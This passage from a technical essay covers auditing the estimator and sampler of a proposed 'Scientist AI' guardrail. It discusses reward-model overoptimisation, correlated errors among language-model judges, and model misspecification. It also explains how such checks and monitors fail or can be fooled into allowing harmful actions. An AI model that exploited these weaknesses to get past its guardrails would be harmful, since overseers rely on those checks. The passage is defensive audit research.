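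They suit the 2026 design because its Predictor answers each question separately. Bengio and colleagues expect that in practice it will never represent an exactly consistent distribution. When answers conflict, at least one must be wrong, and the size of the conflict sets a minimum error. If a system gives an outage a probability of 0.5 and no outage a probability of 0.7, the total is 1.2 instead of 1, so at least one answer is off by 0.10 or more.

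A mistaken posterior can be fully coherent. The one in the hospital example gives T2 a probability of 0.143 and its negation 0.857, which sum to 1. It gives an outage a probability of 0.067, and T2 a probability of 0.643 if an outage occurs. Multiplying the last two gives 0.043, the same as T2's probability of 0.143 times the 0.30 chance of an outage under T2. The posterior would pass every other coherence test too, because p̂ is a probability distribution and coherence tests check only for that.

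Coherence might still predict accuracy in practice, if systems that contradict themselves also tend to forecast badly. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 they generated from news articles, all with known outcomes. From these they built sets of related questions for ten coherence tests.

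They measured incoherence by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent probabilities. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A positive correlation in the table means less coherent forecasters were less accurate.

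| Test | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule with two events | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Limits on the probability of "A and B" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Statement and negation add up to one | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases agree | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) equals its average over B and not-B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten tests combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

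The chain rule test was by far the best predictor of accuracy on the forecasting sites and among the best on the news questions. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation test tended to be less accurate. One possible reason is that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and averaging tests, as Paleka and colleagues note, but fails the chain rule test because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. An auditor with time for only a few tests should therefore start with those on conditional probabilities.

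The combined result is less impressive next to a simple baseline, the error rate on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam for language models. That error rate correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for coherence. A second measure of incoherence, based on how far the answers lie outside ordinary sampling noise, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the relationship arises because stronger models are both more coherent and more accurate, and that they tested a limited selection of forecasters. All the models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for later ones.

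The correlations also compare forecasters with one another. They suggest that a more coherent model is probably a better forecaster. They don't show how accurate a particular model is or which of its coherent answers to trust, and someone judging a single estimator needs to know both.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster by making it more coherent. They replaced GPT-4o mini's answers to related questions with the nearest consistent set, and repeated the adjustment up to four times. The answers became more coherent on the tests used for the adjustment, but they did not become reliably more accurate, or more coherent on other tests. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on coherence could learn to score well on coherence without forecasting any better.

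This warning applies to a Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues describe its training as driven by removing inconsistencies. They intend these to include conflicts with the data, and removing those should improve accuracy. But if training also targets coherence between answers, good results on the same tests become weak evidence. The auditor would need to test relationships between questions that the developer had not trained on.

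### From small problems to open-ended hypotheses

The problems with known answers are the ones that take little computing to solve, so they are not a representative sample of those a Scientist AI would face. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues predicted a bias against theories whose consequences take a lot of computing to work out. An estimator with that bias could do well on five-variable graphs and badly on a theory about a national power grid.

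A developer can partly address this by measuring how the error changes as problems grow from three variables to five, and then to larger graphs where only the arrow probabilities are available. If the error rises, the developer has reason to trust the estimator less on still larger problems. Deleu and colleagues report that their sampler's results varied more at 50 variables, which they attribute partly to a network that had not fitted its target well. They also report that training became harder as the number of observations grew, because the posterior concentrated on a few graphs and a single arrow could change a graph's score enormously. Good results with 100 observations are therefore weak evidence about a system trained on millions of documents.

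Formal problems also resemble the most directly supervised part of the training data. In the 2026 design, a claim is recorded as fact only if it comes from a direct measurement, a program's output or a proof. Any other claim is recorded as something somebody said, and the Predictor has to learn indirectly whether it is true, from how well its truth would explain who said what. Most cases where an auditor can calculate the right likelihood involve the first kind of claim, but many questions about harm involve the second.

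Bengio and colleagues discuss the objection that skill with factual statements may not carry over to fields where the training data contain few such statements. They reply that one underlying fact can explain many people's statements more compactly than separate explanations can, and that new sentences are made of familiar parts. They present both points as premises that developers should test, and suggest that the tests include subjects the training data cover mostly through people's claims.

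An auditor can use problems with a known answer to test whether an estimator's skill carries over when the same problem is presented differently. For example, the auditor could rewrite a five-variable graph and its simulated observations as a page of prose about a hospital network. If the prose contains the same information, the right likelihood stays the same, so any change in the estimator's score comes from the presentation. If the estimator does well on the graph but badly on the prose, its skill has not carried over. Doing well on both means passing a harder test, though still on a problem that somebody could specify completely.

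Many hypotheses of practical interest are not specified precisely enough to determine a likelihood. "The ministry plans to raise tariffs" gives no definite probability to last month's press releases until someone decides how often a ministry with such a plan would publish each kind of statement. Two experts could fill in those details differently and get likelihoods that differ by a factor of eight, even if both calculate correctly. In the formal theory, the prior P0 determines the likelihood because it covers every unstated detail, but nobody can write out that part of the prior for a ministry. An auditor therefore can't compute the right likelihood and can only check the system's predictions against what the ministry does.

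## Testing the estimator on the hypotheses the sampler finds

Developers usually measure an estimator's accuracy on hypotheses they chose in advance. But in use, the system relies on the hypotheses its sampler draws, and a faithful sampler favours those with high scores. Some of these scores are high only because the estimator overrates the hypothesis. An estimator can therefore score almost every hypothesis in a test set accurately and still be badly wrong about the few hypotheses that determine the system's answers.

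### How a faithful sampler collects overestimates

Suppose a million hypotheses have equal priors and equal true likelihoods, so each should have a posterior probability of one in a million. The estimator scores them all correctly except one, which it overrates by a factor of ten million. A faithful sampler draws that hypothesis with probability

10,000,000 ÷ (10,000,000 + 999,999) ≈ 0.91

An auditor who tests 1,000 of the million hypotheses at random misses the overrated one with probability 0.999. If the million hypotheses together imply a 0.20 probability of harm and the overrated one implies none, the system reports a probability of about 0.018. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.10 then allows an action that it should block.

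The table shows what happens if the error is smaller.

| The estimator overrates one hypothesis by a factor of | Its share of the sampler's draws | Chance that 1,000 random hypotheses include it | Chance that 1,000 draws from the sampler include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 91% | 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

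Testing the estimator on the sampler's own draws is much more likely to find the overestimates that affect the answers than testing it on random hypotheses, which is as likely to find a trivial error as a disastrous one.

Small errors can multiply into a factor of ten million. The likelihood of 1,000 observations is a product of 1,000 probabilities, so an estimator that puts each of them 1.6% too high overrates the hypothesis by a factor of nearly eight million. If the errors were high and low equally often, they would mostly cancel.

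Ordinary noise has a milder version of the same effect. Let d again be the logarithm of the estimated likelihood minus the logarithm of the correct one. Suppose that over many equally good hypotheses, d follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. The sampler weights each hypothesis by e^d, so the average of d among its draws is s² instead of zero. With s = 1, a typical estimate is wrong by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, and the sampler's draws are overestimated by a factor of about 2.7 on average. With s = 3, a typical error is a factor of 20, and the average overestimate among the draws is a factor of about 8,000.

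This noise doesn't necessarily distort the probability of harm. If the errors are unrelated to harm and the draws cover many hypotheses, averaging the hypotheses' predictions largely cancels the errors. This fails when a few hypotheses dominate or when the errors together favour one outcome. The second case needs a separate test.

This problem weakens the analogy with proof systems that Fornasiere and colleagues use to justify leaving the generator untrusted. A sound verifier rejects false claims with high probability, whatever strategy the prover uses. Test-set accuracy is an average over the hypotheses in the set, so it gives no such guarantee for hypotheses that a powerful generator finds by searching for high scores.

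### Experiments on optimising a learned score

The closest experiments come from chatbot training. A developer trains a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Beyond some point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without collecting large numbers of human judgements, by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score. One optimisation method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with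 the highest proxy score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n it followed the curve

R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

where R is the gain in gold score and α and β are fitted constants. In this formula d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's original distribution. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the damage.

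If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent bell-shaped noise of equal variance, the gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score and never fall. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. A sampler that searches a large space of theories could fail in the same way.

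Gao and colleagues found that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons tended to have similar gold scores after best-of-1,000 selection, whatever their size and amount of training data. They call this weak evidence. It suggests that an ordinary test set can help a developer choose between estimators, though test error doesn't show how far the chosen one can be trusted under optimisation.

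Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and measured how much additional training data helps. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while a curve in log M explained almost as much (99.0%) and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The pattern persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

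If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the safe amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, grows only with log M. These figures are a best case, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to find where selection should stop, and a developer with only the proxy can't find that point.

### Sampling in proportion to a score

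A sampler in a Scientist AI draws hypotheses in proportion to prior times likelihood instead of searching for the highest score, which protects against modest errors in the estimator. In the example with a million hypotheses, a system that picks the highest score would choose the overrated hypothesis every time, even if the estimator overrated it by only 1%. A faithful sampler would draw a hypothesis overrated by a factor of ten only once in 100,000 draws. The overrated hypothesis would make up over half of the draws if it were overrated by a factor of a million, the number of equally good competitors.

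Aouad and colleagues tested a method very close to this. Exponential tilting draws an answer y with probability proportional to

π0(y) × exp(b × r̂(y))

where π0 is the original distribution, r̂ the proxy score and b a number that sets the strength of the optimisation. If π0 is the prior, r̂ is the logarithm of the estimated likelihood and b is 1, the result is exactly the estimator's posterior. The highest gold score under tilting followed the same curve as under best-of-n, with almost the same fit. The benefit of more data therefore grew in the same way under both methods, although this leaves open whether they lose equally much when optimisation goes too far.

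A developer can choose b in the chatbot experiments, but Bayes' rule fixes it at 1 for a Scientist AI. As the system takes in more data, the differences between log-likelihoods grow, and the sampler favours high-scoring hypotheses more strongly. Reducing b to 0.5 cuts the factor of ten million to about 3,200, and the overrated hypothesis then gets only 0.3% of the draws. But it also weakens genuine evidence, so a theory that really makes the data 10,000 times as probable as its rival is favoured by a factor of only 100.

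Gao and colleagues found that penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original distribution worked like stopping earlier, and gave no better gold score at a given distance from that distribution. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. Proportional sampling probably helps in the same limited way, by restraining the optimisation without correcting the scores.

### Rescoring the sampler's draws

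An auditor can look for these overestimates directly:

1. Draw a few hundred hypotheses independently from the sampler, using data like those the system will meet in use.
2. Estimate the likelihood of each again with a more expensive method. This might be a sum over many more combinations of unstated circumstances, a long simulation, a panel of experts or, for small problems, an exact calculation.
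3. Do the same for the ordinary test set, with hypotheses of similar length and subject.
4. Compare the log errors, d, in the two groups.

In the example with a million hypotheses, the average of d on the test set would almost certainly be zero. On the sampler's draws it would be about 14.7, because 91% of the draws have an error of 16.1, the logarithm of ten million. If an estimator instead multiplied every likelihood by the same factor, the two averages would be equal.

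Some gap is normal. If the test-set errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the s² rule predicts a gap of 0.25, or an average overestimate of 28% among the draws. A gap of 3, or a factor of 20, would suggest that the test set missed rare, large errors.

The expensive method can be noisy, as long as its errors are unrelated to the estimator's. It wasn't used to choose the hypotheses, so it is no more likely to overestimate them than to underestimate them. This stops being true once a developer uses the new scores to decide which hypotheses to keep. Checking the ones kept requires another independent score.

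If the auditor rescores 300 draws and finds none that the estimator seriously overrates, the auditor can be 95% confident that such hypotheses make up less than about 1% of what the sampler draws. Removing them all would then change the system's probability for any event by at most about one percentage point. This test limits how much these overestimates can affect the answer, and it doesn't require a list of all the hypotheses.

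Fresh data can replace a resource-intensive method. If the sampler favours a theory because the estimator overestimates its fit to last year's traffic logs, the theory should do worse on this year's. However, someone has to work out what the theory predicts for this year without using the estimator, which might overestimate the new fit for the same reason.

#### Repairs and repeated rounds

A developer who finds an overestimate will want to correct it and retrain both networks. The retrained sampler then draws the hypothesis with the next-largest overestimate more often. Suppose the estimator also overrates a second hypothesis by a factor of a million. This hypothesis gets about 8% of the draws while the larger error remains, and 50% once the developer corrects that error. The auditor therefore has to repeat the test with new draws after each repair.

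Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to calculate the value of such rounds for chatbots, but did not test the result with repeated rounds. They assumed that each round trains a new reward model on fresh feedback and that the fitted constants stay the same. The gain in the final gold score then grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 10 rounds to 100 only doubles it. The rounds don't reduce the loss from selecting on ordinary noise.

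#### Underestimates

Rescoring the sampler's draws is a poor way to find hypotheses that the estimator underrates, because the sampler rarely draws them. In the hospital example, the estimator underrated the dangerous theory T2 by a factor of eight, and T2 still made up 14% of the draws. If the factor had been 8,000, T2 would have made up 0.017%, and the chance of it appearing in 300 draws would have been 5%.

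An auditor can widen the search by training another sampler on the square root of the estimated likelihood. That sampler would draw T2 about 0.85% of the time, so 300 draws would have a 92% chance of including it. For a guardrail, it also makes sense to write down theories under which the action would be dangerous and rescore them directly, whether or not the sampler proposes them. A mistakenly low score for one of these theories is the error most likely to let a harmful action through.

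### A second estimator as evidence

When no resource-intensive method is available to check the estimator, a developer may train a second estimator and see whether the two agree. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy the more often the second estimator repeats the original's mistakes.

Suppose 20% of the original's scores on the sampler's draws are seriously wrong. Assume that the second estimator always agrees with a correct score and repeats a wrong one with probability r. After the two agree, the probability that the score is wrong is

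0.2 × r ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × r)

With r = 0.01, agreement cuts the probability of error from 20% to 0.25%. With r = 0.6, the probability falls only to 13%. It would take about nine estimators with r = 0.6, each independently likely to repeat the error, to match the evidence from one with r = 0.01. In practice they are unlikely to be independent, because whatever led the second estimator to repeat a mistake, such as a misconception in the training text, may well affect the third.

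#### How often language models share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on one leaderboard (71 models) and 42% on the other (349 models). Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

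The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not r. If a second model misses 70% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, it repeats 42% of the first model's errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that takes account of the probabilities a model gives to each answer:

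κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the agreement between two independent models with the same accuracies, so κ is zero for independent models and positive for models that share mistakes. Across 130 models, κ was higher among the more capable ones, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. A developer who uses one language model to check another from the same family should expect them to agree too often.

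More recent studies express the overlap as a number of independent opinions. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their effective number is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators was treated as correct. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied models that chose the better of two answers. The task in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is closer to an estimator's: GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave probabilities for 568 forecasting questions.

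| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading models and five small open ones | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 (calculated from the correlation) |

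Part of the forecasting correlation comes from chance in the outcomes, because even perfect forecasters are all off by 0.7 in the same direction when an event with a true probability of 0.3 happens. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

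The results for the three leading models make r = 0.6 realistic. Each model was wrong on about 8% of the pairs. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, a second judge with the same error rate is wrong on 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%, of the pairs that the first gets wrong. Each pair has only two possible answers, so when the second judge is also wrong, it gives the same wrong answer. Nobody has established that the errors of likelihood estimators overlap as much, but those of two estimators trained on much the same text easily could.

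#### Making the second estimator more useful

Retraining the same network from a different random starting point adds little independence. When Hossain and colleagues retrained a Qwen judge this way, the two versions' errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Mixing kinds of model helped more, with an error correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, though a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 still did better, at 93.3%. For a Scientist AI, a simulation or a statistical formula is likely to differ from the estimator even more than another language model does.

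A developer might also train the sampler on both estimators' scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports a benefit from this approach for chatbots. The result depends on how the developer combines the scores. If only one of two estimators makes the ten-million-fold error, averaging their likelihoods still gives the overrated hypothesis 83% of the draws. Averaging the logarithms gives it 0.3%, and taking the lower score removes the problem. If both make the error, none of these methods helps. Taking the lower score is also risky for a guardrail, because a low score from either estimator is then enough to suppress a theory that predicts harm.

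Once the sampler has trained on both estimators, their agreement on its draws is no longer independent evidence, because the sampler favours hypotheses that both overrate. It is better to keep at least one estimator out of training and use it only for the audit.

The developer can measure r on problems with known answers. If the original estimator makes 50 known errors and the second estimator repeats 30 of them, r is about 0.6, with a 95% range of roughly 0.46 to 0.74. Even with r that high, disagreement remains useful because at least one of the two scores must be wrong. Hypotheses on which the estimators disagree are therefore good candidates for resource-intensive rescoring when resources are limited.

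## Testing predictions against what happens in the world

The exact posterior, Pn, can remain far from the world distribution, P*, even when the sampler is faithful and the likelihoods are correct. This can happen because the prior is poor, data are scarce or the list of hypotheses leaves out the truth. An auditor can look for this gap by comparing the system's predictions with real data and outcomes.

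### Misspecification

Suppose a system can express only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 70% of the time, and gives each a prior of one half. In fact the coin is fair. After 50 heads in 100 flips, the posterior odds in favour of 40% are

(0.4 ÷ 0.7)^50 × (0.6 ÷ 0.3)^50 ≈ 794 to 1

The system now assigns a probability of 99.9% to a false hypothesis, although every step of the calculation is right. More data makes this worse, and after 500 heads in 1,000 flips the odds in favor of that hypothesis are about 10^29 to 1.

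A poor prior does less lasting damage. Suppose the list also included the correct value, 50%, with a prior of only 1%, and the other two hypotheses shared the rest equally. The correct hypothesis would typically become more probable than 40% after about 190 flips, and after 500 heads in 1,000 flips it would be about 15 million times as probable.

The general result uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a hypothesis h is

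D(P* ‖ h) = Σ P*(x) × log [P*(x) ÷ h(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible observations x. It measures how much worse h predicts an observation than P* does, on average and in logarithms. With independent observations, each one shifts the log odds between two hypotheses by the difference between their divergences, on average. The posterior therefore concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, whether or not it is true. Robert Berk proved a version of this in 1966. For the fair coin, the divergence is 0.020 for the 40% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 70% hypothesis. The difference of 0.067 adds up to 6.68 over 100 flips, and e^6.68 is about 794.

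The divergence is measured over all the data, so the hypothesis nearest to the truth overall may be far from it about harm. Suppose theory A predicts a hospital's network traffic slightly better than theory B, with a log-likelihood 0.0001 higher per log entry. But A gives each update a 0.01 probability of causing an outage, while B gives it 0.20. The data contain a million log entries and 50 past updates, 10 of which caused outages. The outage record favours B by about 2 billion to 1, but the log entries favour A by about 10^43 to 1. The posterior ends up strongly favouring A, so the guardrail uses an outage probability of 0.01 even though 20% of past updates caused outages. An auditor should therefore test predictions about harm separately from predictions in general.

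#### Proposed remedies

*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) reviews methods for models that can only be simulated, and sorts the remedies for misspecification into three groups. Some methods summarise the data in a way that is less sensitive to the model's flaws, some replace the standard Bayesian update with a generalised one, and others add parameters that describe how the model might be wrong.

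One generalised update raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a way to prevent overconfidence, citing work by Grünwald and van Ommen. With a power of 0.5, the odds after 100 flips are 28 instead of 794. The system still settles on 40%, but more slowly.

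In *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025) instead aim to find the member of the model that is closest to the truth by some chosen measure. Their confidence sets for that member remain valid when the model is wrong, but the closest member may still predict badly.

Other methods deal with corrupted data. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) reports reliable results when the data contain outliers. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for inference with neural networks, suggests adding outliers to the simulated training data, although this somewhat reduces accuracy on clean data. These methods help when most of the data fit the model, but they don't supply a theory that the model lacks.

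### What LawZero's framework assumes

Bengio and colleagues (2026) rule out misspecification by requiring that at least one causal model the system can express is correct, meaning that the prior conditioned on that model equals P*. They defend this by pointing out that models can be written in natural language, mathematics or code of any length, which covers every known scientific model. This answers the coin example well, because such a system could express "the coin is fair".

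But there must also be enough data to favor the correct model. Suppose it is 1,000 bits longer than a false model, and each extra bit halves its prior. Its total log-likelihood must then be 693 higher for the two models to be equally probable. If its log-likelihood is only 0.0001 higher per observation, that takes about 7 million observations.

The paper also requires informative data. As the dataset grows, it must eventually reveal as much about the causal model as all observable variables could. This condition applies only in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular dataset is informative. For example, a hospital could collect traffic logs for years without recording the kind of update that causes outages.

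Finally, the mechanism behind every future variable must be the same as one that governed some past variable. This assumption is safe for the laws of physics, which Bengio and colleagues give as an example, but less safe for patterns in how people and software behave. If attackers change tactics once a guardrail is in use, a system that learned the old tactics will mispredict the new ones, even though the laws of physics haven't changed. The system could avoid this by learning how attackers choose their tactics, but only if past data contain enough evidence about those choices.

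The safety theorem doesn't test these assumptions, because it uses Pn to measure danger. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, according to Pn, deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. If Pn gives almost no weight to a real hazard, a Predictor that does the same may not count as dangerous, and the theorem's bound may not cover it. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether Pn accounts for such hazards. They need to assume separately that a guardrail using Pn would be safe over a whole deployment, and a developer has to check or assume this for each kind of harm. Deliberately slanted priors or data could also violate this assumption, so tests for outcome-directed bias are needed.

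### Comparing the data with the hypotheses' predictions

An auditor can look for misspecification without waiting for new outcomes by comparing the real data with data simulated from the system's hypotheses. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, suggests starting with data simulated under the prior and checking that the real data fall within the simulated range. A more thorough test is to train a network to estimate how probable any dataset is under the simulations. An exceptionally low estimate for the real data suggests the model is wrong.

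A posterior predictive check simulates data from the hypotheses the system favours after seeing the real data. *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023) describes these checks as a common way to evaluate models. In the coin example, the favoured hypothesis of 40% would produce 50 or more heads in 100 flips only 2.7% of the time. It would produce 200 or more heads in 400 flips about once in 30,000 attempts. With more flips, the system becomes more certain of the false hypothesis, but the check also gives a clearer warning.

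The check finds only errors that affect the quantity the auditor compares. Suppose 100 coin flips alternate between heads and tails. The hypothesis of independent fair flips fits the number of heads perfectly, but it predicts about 50 switches between heads and tails, and there are 99. For a guardrail, it makes sense to compare quantities related to harm, such as how often outages happen and whether they cluster.

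Schmitt and colleagues call posterior predictive checks an indirect measure of misspecification, because the checks depend on the quality of the computed posterior. If a Scientist AI fails one, the cause may be an error in either network rather than in the hypotheses, so the auditor needs to test the networks as well.

### Detecting unfamiliar data

Misspecification can also make the networks less reliable. A Markov chain run on the coin would still find the exact posterior for the two available hypotheses. *BayesFlow 2* warns that when real data differ from the simulations a network was trained on, the network's answers may differ from the posterior that its own model implies. The inference machine that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 would face this risk, because it would learn largely from cases that the world model generates. A sampler could likewise agree with its estimator on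 simulated data but not on real data, so an auditor should run the consistency check on both.

Schmitt and colleagues built a test that flags unfamiliar data. A network compresses each dataset into a short list of numbers, and training makes these summaries follow a standard bell curve when the data come from the simulator. The test flags real data if their summaries are too far from that distribution. They set the threshold so that the test would flag 5% of simulated datasets.

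In one experiment, Schmitt and colleagues used the network to infer features of human decision-making from reaction times. They contaminated 10% of the observations with fast guesses, slow responses or both, and compared the network's posterior with the one a Markov chain method computed for the same model.

| Contamination | Distance from the reference posterior | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
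| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Both | 1.90 | 2.33 |

The alarm score rose and fell with the error here, but it matched the error less well in an experiment on handwriting. A network was trained to infer writing style from the digits 0 to 4, given the identity of each digit. On unusual styles of those digits, the alarm score was 0.165 and the typical error was 0.896. On the digit 9, which was not in the training data, the score was 15 times as high but the error was smaller, at 0.693. An auditor can therefore treat a high score as a reason to investigate, but not as an estimate of how wrong the answer is.

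#### What the absence of an alarm is worth

Schmitt and colleagues also tested the alarm on a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany. They simulated data from three altered versions of the model, each missing one part, and measured how often the alarm went off.

| Missing part | Detected from one time series | Detected from five time series |
|---|---|---|
| Public health interventions | 99.8% | About 100% |
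| How cases get observed and reported | 78.9% | About 100% |
| A stage in which people carry the virus | 63.1% | About 100% |

The real German data from March and April 2020 did not trigger the alarm, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because Germany provides only one time series. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% chance that the model wrongly leaves out the carrier stage. A correct model stays below the threshold 95% of the time and the faulty one 36.9% of the time, so seeing no alarm lowers the probability of that fault only to 28%.

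Whether the alarm is raised also depends on what information the summary keeps. In a simpler experiment, a summary of two numbers was enough to infer the two unknown averages but did not reveal errors in the assumed noise. A summary of four numbers did reveal them, though the network's inferences were also less accurate on the faulty data. Slight contamination can also go undetected. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) applies a correction only when a similar test detects misspecification. It attributes a sudden drop in one of its results to contamination too small to trigger the correction.

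Some errors produce data that look entirely familiar. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) summarises an argument by Li and colleagues that detectors trained only on familiar data measure whether an input looks atypical, not whether it comes from a different source. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) gives an example in which a real pendulum gradually loses energy, but the simulator models it as swinging forever. In the data summary the network uses, the slowing pendulum resembles an ideal one with a smaller swing, so the network infers the wrong swing even though the data look normal. Finding the error requires further information, such as measurements of pendulums with a known swing. A theory of harm could fail in the same way if it attributed the available records to the wrong cause.

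False alarms become a problem when the data are hard to model. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested a detector on images of handwritten digits, in batches of 1,000, with a target of 5% false alarms. Batches of familiar images triggered it 17.8% of the time at a resolution of 7 by 7 pixels and 82.3% of the time at 28 by 28. The detector's model of the familiar images was imperfect, and large batches made its errors detectable. No model of the whole world will be exact, so with enough data a Scientist AI's alarm would probably go off constantly. Its developer would have to decide which differences between the model and the data matter for predictions of harm.

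### Scoring forecasts of real outcomes

The most direct test is to record the system's forecasts and later compare them with what happens. The auditor should use questions that resolve after the training data end, because otherwise the system may have learned the answers.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if a forecaster can expect the best score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score has this property. If an event has a true probability p and the forecast is r, the expected score is

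p × (1 − r)² + (1 − p) × r² = p × (1 − p) + (r − p)²

The term p × (1 − p) comes from chance and is the same for every forecaster. The term (r − p)² is the penalty for error and is zero only when r equals p. Suppose the dangerous theory T2 is correct in the hospital example, so 30% of updates cause an outage. A perfect forecaster would score 0.210 on average, the exact posterior's forecast of 0.183 would score 0.224, and the mistaken estimator's forecast of 0.067 would score 0.264. The difference between the last two scores is small compared with the 0.210 due to chance, so it takes many outcomes to detect.

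The Brier score is a poor choice for forecasts of rare harms. A forecast of one in 10,000 for an event with a true probability of one in 1,000 adds less than one millionth to the expected score. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, is also proper and penalises such mistakes more heavily.

Calibration alone doesn't ensure that a system can distinguish safe updates from dangerous ones. If 18.3% of all updates cause outages, a system that always outputs 0.183 is perfectly calibrated, but a guardrail with a threshold of 0.10 would block every update.

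#### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether 0.183 or 0.067 is the better estimate of the probability of an outage, and starts with even odds. Each outage multiplies the odds in favour of 0.183 by 2.75, and each update without an outage multiplies them by 0.875. If 0.183 is correct, the logarithm of the odds rises by an average of

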